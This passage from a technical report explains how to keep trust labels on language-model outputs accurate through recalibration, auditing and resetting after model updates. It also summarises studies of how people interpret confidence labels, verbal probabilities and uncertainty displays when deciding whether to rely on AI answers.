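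| Weight the old calibration data | Collecting new inputs, without marking them | The error rate on the new mix, with methods designed for weighted data | Only the mix of inputs has changed, and the weights are right |
| Set separate cut-offs by group | A calibration sample for every group | The error rate in each group, whatever the mix | Scores and errors within each group are unchanged |
| Reset after a model update | A new marked sample for each version | The error rate for the new version | The inputs stay the same |

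**Recalibrating on local examples** is the most dependable response, because it doesn't require knowing what changed. It also needs fewer examples than one might expect. Salem and colleagues set a cut-off for Llama-3.1-8B on a hard set of exam questions and applied it to the science questions, where its coverage (the share of answers trusted) was 29%. With 25 local examples and a 10% error target, no cut-off could pass, because reaching 95% confidence takes at least 29 trusted answers, even if all of them are correct. Fifty examples gave 28% coverage, 100 gave 56% and 500 gave 70%. Adding the old examples to the 500 local ones reduced coverage to 42%. *SCOPE*, whose guarantee holds only on average, reached most of its eventual coverage with 200 local examples.

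**Auditing** shows a developer when to recalibrate. Suppose the promised error rate is 5%, and an auditor checks 200 random trusted answers every month and raises the alarm if 16 or more are wrong. This gives a false alarm in about 4% of months if the true rate is still 5%, and detects a rise to 10% in about 86% of months. Smaller increases take longer to detect, and people will already have used the wrong answers by then.

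**Weighting** makes the old calibration set resemble the new inputs. If 900 of 1,000 calibration questions were easy and 100 were hard, but new questions are evenly split, each easy example gets a weight of 0.56 and each hard one a weight of 5. This makes estimates less precise because they depend so much on the 100 hard examples. By the usual formula, the weighted set gives only as much precision as about 360 equally weighted examples. Weighting can't help if the old set lacked a kind of question or if hard questions have become harder. When Salem and colleagues weighted the exam questions, Llama's coverage on the science questions rose from 29% to 38%, still far below the 70% from 500 local examples.

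**Separate cut-offs** protect against a changing mix because the overall trusted error rate is an average of the groups' rates. If each group stays under 10%, so does any combination of them. In the test with more hard questions, separate cut-offs reduced Qwen3-4B's failures from 47% of trials to none, mostly because they were stricter. Salem and colleagues compared their full grouping method with a single cut-off that trusted the same share of answers, and the single cut-off protected the groups about equally well in five of six comparisons. The grouping method's advantage is that it sets a safe level of strictness by itself, whereas the single cut-off's level had to be copied from it. Separate cut-offs also require more answers to be marked. With five groups and a 10% target, a Bonferroni correction requires at least 44 trusted answers per group, even if all of them are correct.

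**A threshold must be reset after a model update**, even when the new model is better. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and one borderline case, and found that updates could raise average accuracy while turning some right answers into wrong ones. No single score could identify those answers in every setting. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new versions worked best on harder mathematics and code.

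Compressing a model's weights also counts as an update. Salem and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-4B after reducing its weights from 16 bits to 4. The trusted error rate stayed at about 7%, but coverage fell from 85% to 76%. For Gemma-3-4B, coverage fell from 29% to 6%. These results show that a new cut-off can keep the error rate down after compression, but not that the old one would have done so.

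If a language model marks the answers, updating that model can also change the measured error rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared versions of three judge models. Switching versions changed verdicts 12, 35 and 14 percentage points more often than rerunning the same version. The paper proposes having both versions judge a fixed set of examples before the switch. Otherwise, a developer may see the error rate among trusted answers jump and tighten the cut-off, even though only the marking has changed.

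## How people read trust labels

Recalibration can keep a label's error rate at its intended level. But when nobody except the user checks the output, the label's benefit also depends on how the user responds to it. Even an accurate label won't improve decisions if everyone ignores it, and it can make them worse if people misread it.

An experiment on how people read trust labels has to measure reliance on correct and wrong outputs separately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. It defines *over-reliance* as the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and *under-reliance* as the share of correct AI answers that the person does not switch to.

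Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates at which people follow correct and wrong AI answers. Suppose a label makes people follow 90% of correct answers instead of 80%, and 60% of wrong answers instead of 50%. On 100 yes-or-no questions, they get six more right if the AI is right 80% of the time, the same number right if it is right half the time, and six fewer right if it is right 20% of the time. In all three cases, the label has only made people more willing to follow the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates that willingness from the ability to tell good advice from bad, which a trust label is supposed to improve.

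### How likely is "likely"?

Many labels are words, and people attach very different numbers to the same word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The intelligence agencies officially define each term as a range, such as 55–80% for "likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

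The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| How the official range appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
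| In a pop-up when the mouse was over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Adding a range therefore helps a lot if readers can't avoid seeing it. Fewer than half of the people given a link or a pop-up ever used it. This is a problem for interfaces that put the meaning of a label behind a "Learn more" button.

Developers can't rely on a probability word having an agreed meaning, because even official bodies define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. The gap between intended and perceived meaning can be larger for words that describe small risks. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, reports that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. If a company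 calls errors "rare" because 1% of answers are wrong, readers may expect 10% to be wrong.

### Confidence labels on chatbot answers

Another problem with "high confidence" is that people disagree about what the confidence refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues investigated this in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) with interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with Americans who already used AI.

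In one interview study, all eight participants, aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will check less than someone who expects 15 answers in 100 to be wrong.

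In the survey of 1,000 people, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health questions, compared with 42% for games and role-play. About 95% said they checked answers at least sometimes, mostly by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

The experiment had 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. For example, the wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Beneath it, participants saw one of these:

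- nothing;
- a "high" or "low" confidence label, either as plain text or in a more prominent bubble;
- a confidence of 85% or 30%;
- icons for the answer's sources, with or without wording that expressed high or low confidence.

On a five-point scale, people gave answers marked as high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and answers marked as low confidence 3.62. The same participants also gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. So the randomly assigned confidence level affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, and the effect of the confidence level did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers.

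Text labels produced slightly more initial trust than percentages did, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between types of indicator disappeared, and trust depended overwhelmingly on correctness.

That null result could hide real effects. The test compared types of indicator, and the average for each confidence indicator combined people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. An indicator that raised trust in one group and lowered it in the other could therefore look the same as no indicator. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further after high-confidence indicators (by 0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). They conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly, but the larger drop may also reflect higher initial trust.

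The main limitation is that participants gave their opinion of one screenshot and didn't have to act on the answer, so the experiment can't show whether any of the indicators would reduce over-reliance or under-reliance. In ordinary use, people often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they may have only their first impression to go on.

### Five ways to present the same AI

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, did measure decisions. They asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and three of those groups also got some information about its reliability:

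- One group learned at the start that the model was 80% accurate.
- Another saw the model's confidence in each prediction.
- A third saw its accuracy on similar people. To calculate this, the researchers trained a decision tree to sort people into groups according to where the model tended to make mistakes, and displayed the share of correct predictions in each group.

The researchers deliberately made four of the eight errors misleading, with confidence and similar-case accuracy both above 80%. For the other four, both were below 80%, which was a fair warning.

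The first column of results below comes directly from the study. The other columns are approximate, calculated from its regression equations for a participant of average age and practice-round performance.

| Information shown | Correct decisions | Followed correct predictions | Followed errors with low confidence | Followed errors with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
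| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 62% | 84% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Stating the overall accuracy did not significantly improve decisions compared with having no AI. This makes sense, since "80% accurate" is the same for every case and can't help anyone decide which predictions to reject. Showing the model's confidence and showing similar cases each significantly improved decisions compared with having no AI, by one or two correct decisions out of 40. The 2.5-point gain from similar cases over showing the prediction alone could still be chance.

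Most of the improvement came from people following correct predictions more often. They rejected more low-confidence errors but fewer high-confidence ones, so the total number of errors they accepted hardly changed.

The later paper *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this study to recommend giving doctors information about similar cases, which it describes as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this well. People who saw similar cases followed the AI's confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed those errors slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference wasn't significant, and the group with confidence scores had the highest average result. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, and they got feedback after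 every answer, which doctors rarely do.

### Bars, coloured words and disclaimers

Researchers have tested more formats with language models, with mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a bar with a single percentage, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or words shaded a darker red when the model had given them a lower probability. Everyone could search the web or open links before deciding.

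In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had people answer logic questions from a law school entrance test, see advice from GPT-4o, and answer again. Some saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted. Others saw the same disclaimer under every piece of advice, reminding them to verify the information.

| Study | Display | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
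| Villavicencio and colleagues | None | 83% | 52% |
| | Percentage bar | 77% | 55% |
| | Percentage for each step | 82% | 52% |
| | Coloured words | 89% | 57% |
| Bo and colleagues | None | 66% | 56% |
| | Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| | Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% |

The two studies count "following" differently, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful. None of these displays significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers in either study.

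Colouring words made people in the medical study agree with the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong, but it significantly reduced over-reliance in the logic study. It also seemed to make people in the logic study reject more good advice, although this could be due to chance.

The fixed disclaimer was the only display in the logic study that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. It was identical under every answer, so people couldn't have used it to decide which advice to reject, but it may have prompted them to think harder about the question. Each person saw it only a few times, however, and Bo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade through alarm fatigue. When people estimated the number of objects in a picture instead, no display reliably improved that balance.

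*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, on one set of reasoning problems, people scored 25% when working alone and 54–61% when shown an AI's answer. Adding the AI's predicted probabilities, explanations or heatmaps made no significant difference.

The clearest success is an older study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), in which people compared cars using a search tool based on a language model. Colour highlighting that warned of possibly incorrect information made people substantially more likely to spot errors, and their decisions became more accurate. The highlighting probably worked partly because a doubtful figure for a car's cargo space is easy to look up. A medical claim or a logical argument is much harder to check, even for someone who knows where to look.

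### Do trusted errors do more harm?

A common objection to trust labels is that people stop checking outputs marked "trusted", so the errors among them do more damage than they would without a label. The income study supports the part about individual errors. People who saw a high confidence score on a wrong output rejected it about 6% of the time, while people who saw no score rejected about 16% of the same errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people reported slightly more confidence in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

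People who check less don't always accept more errors, though. In the medical study, people who saw a percentage for each step ran fewer searches and opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Yet both groups accepted wrong answers about equally often. Checking may not have helped much on such hard questions. One participant who described verifying answers carefully still got only half of them right.

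Some reduction in checking is also the purpose of the label, since it frees time for doubtful outputs. What matters is whether the extra errors caught there outnumber the extra errors missed elsewhere. If people check outputs themselves, a label reduces the number of errors they accept when

sensitivity × rise in catch rate among flagged errors > (1 − sensitivity) × fall in catch rate among trusted errors.

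In the income study, half of the errors had low confidence, so sensitivity was 50%. Showing confidence raised the catch rate for those errors by about 12 points and lowered it by about 10 points for the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Offsetting a 10-point fall among trusted errors would take a rise of only 2.5 points among flagged errors at 80% sensitivity, but 40 points at 20% sensitivity, which is far more than any of these displays achieved.

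The objection is therefore strongest for models whose remaining errors are mostly consistent, because uncertainty scores flag few of those errors. It is weaker when the label is sensitive and people use the time they save. In PRAIM, for example, radiologists using the system found more cancers than those who did not, even though they spent less time on mammograms tagged normal.

The formula also leaves out correct outputs. A label can improve people's decisions by leading them to accept more correct answers, even if they catch no more errors. Most of the gain in the income study came this way.

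### Marking only doubt, or stating the error rate

One response to the objection is to mark only doubtful outputs, so that no wrong answer is marked as trustworthy. *HoT* (2025) shows why marks of approval are risky. It presents a method that highlights the facts an answer relies on. Because the highlights might lead users to accept wrong answers, a second model rated its confidence in each highlighted passage. It gave high ratings to 79% of the passages in correct answers, but also to 73% of those in wrong answers. Low ratings were more informative, going to 6% of the passages in correct answers and 14% of those in wrong answers. An interface that showed only the low ratings would lose little useful information and would avoid endorsing most of the passages in wrong answers. The paper did not test how people respond to the ratings.

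Accurate warnings can correct both too much trust and too little. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had overrated a flawed answer trusted the model less after seeing its errors highlighted, while people who had rated it poorly trusted the model more. But the researchers wrote the scores by hand, so the result shows what nearly perfect flags might do. With real scores, readers may take the absence of a warning as approval. That could explain why coloured words increased agreement in the medical study, since an answer with only a few dark red words can look mostly safe.

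A developer can also replace "trusted" or "high confidence" with the label's observed error rate, such as "About 5 in 100 answers with this label were wrong." This avoids the ambiguity of probability words and makes clear what the number refers to. Unlike a system's overall accuracy, the rate is calculated separately for trusted and flagged outputs. Of these experiments, the income study came closest to testing this idea, because its similar-case display showed the model's observed accuracy for a group of cases. Its results suggest a modest benefit, along with some extra trust in the remaining errors. The rate would have to come from recent outputs like the user's own, and Wintle and colleagues' results suggest showing it next to the label, without requiring a click.
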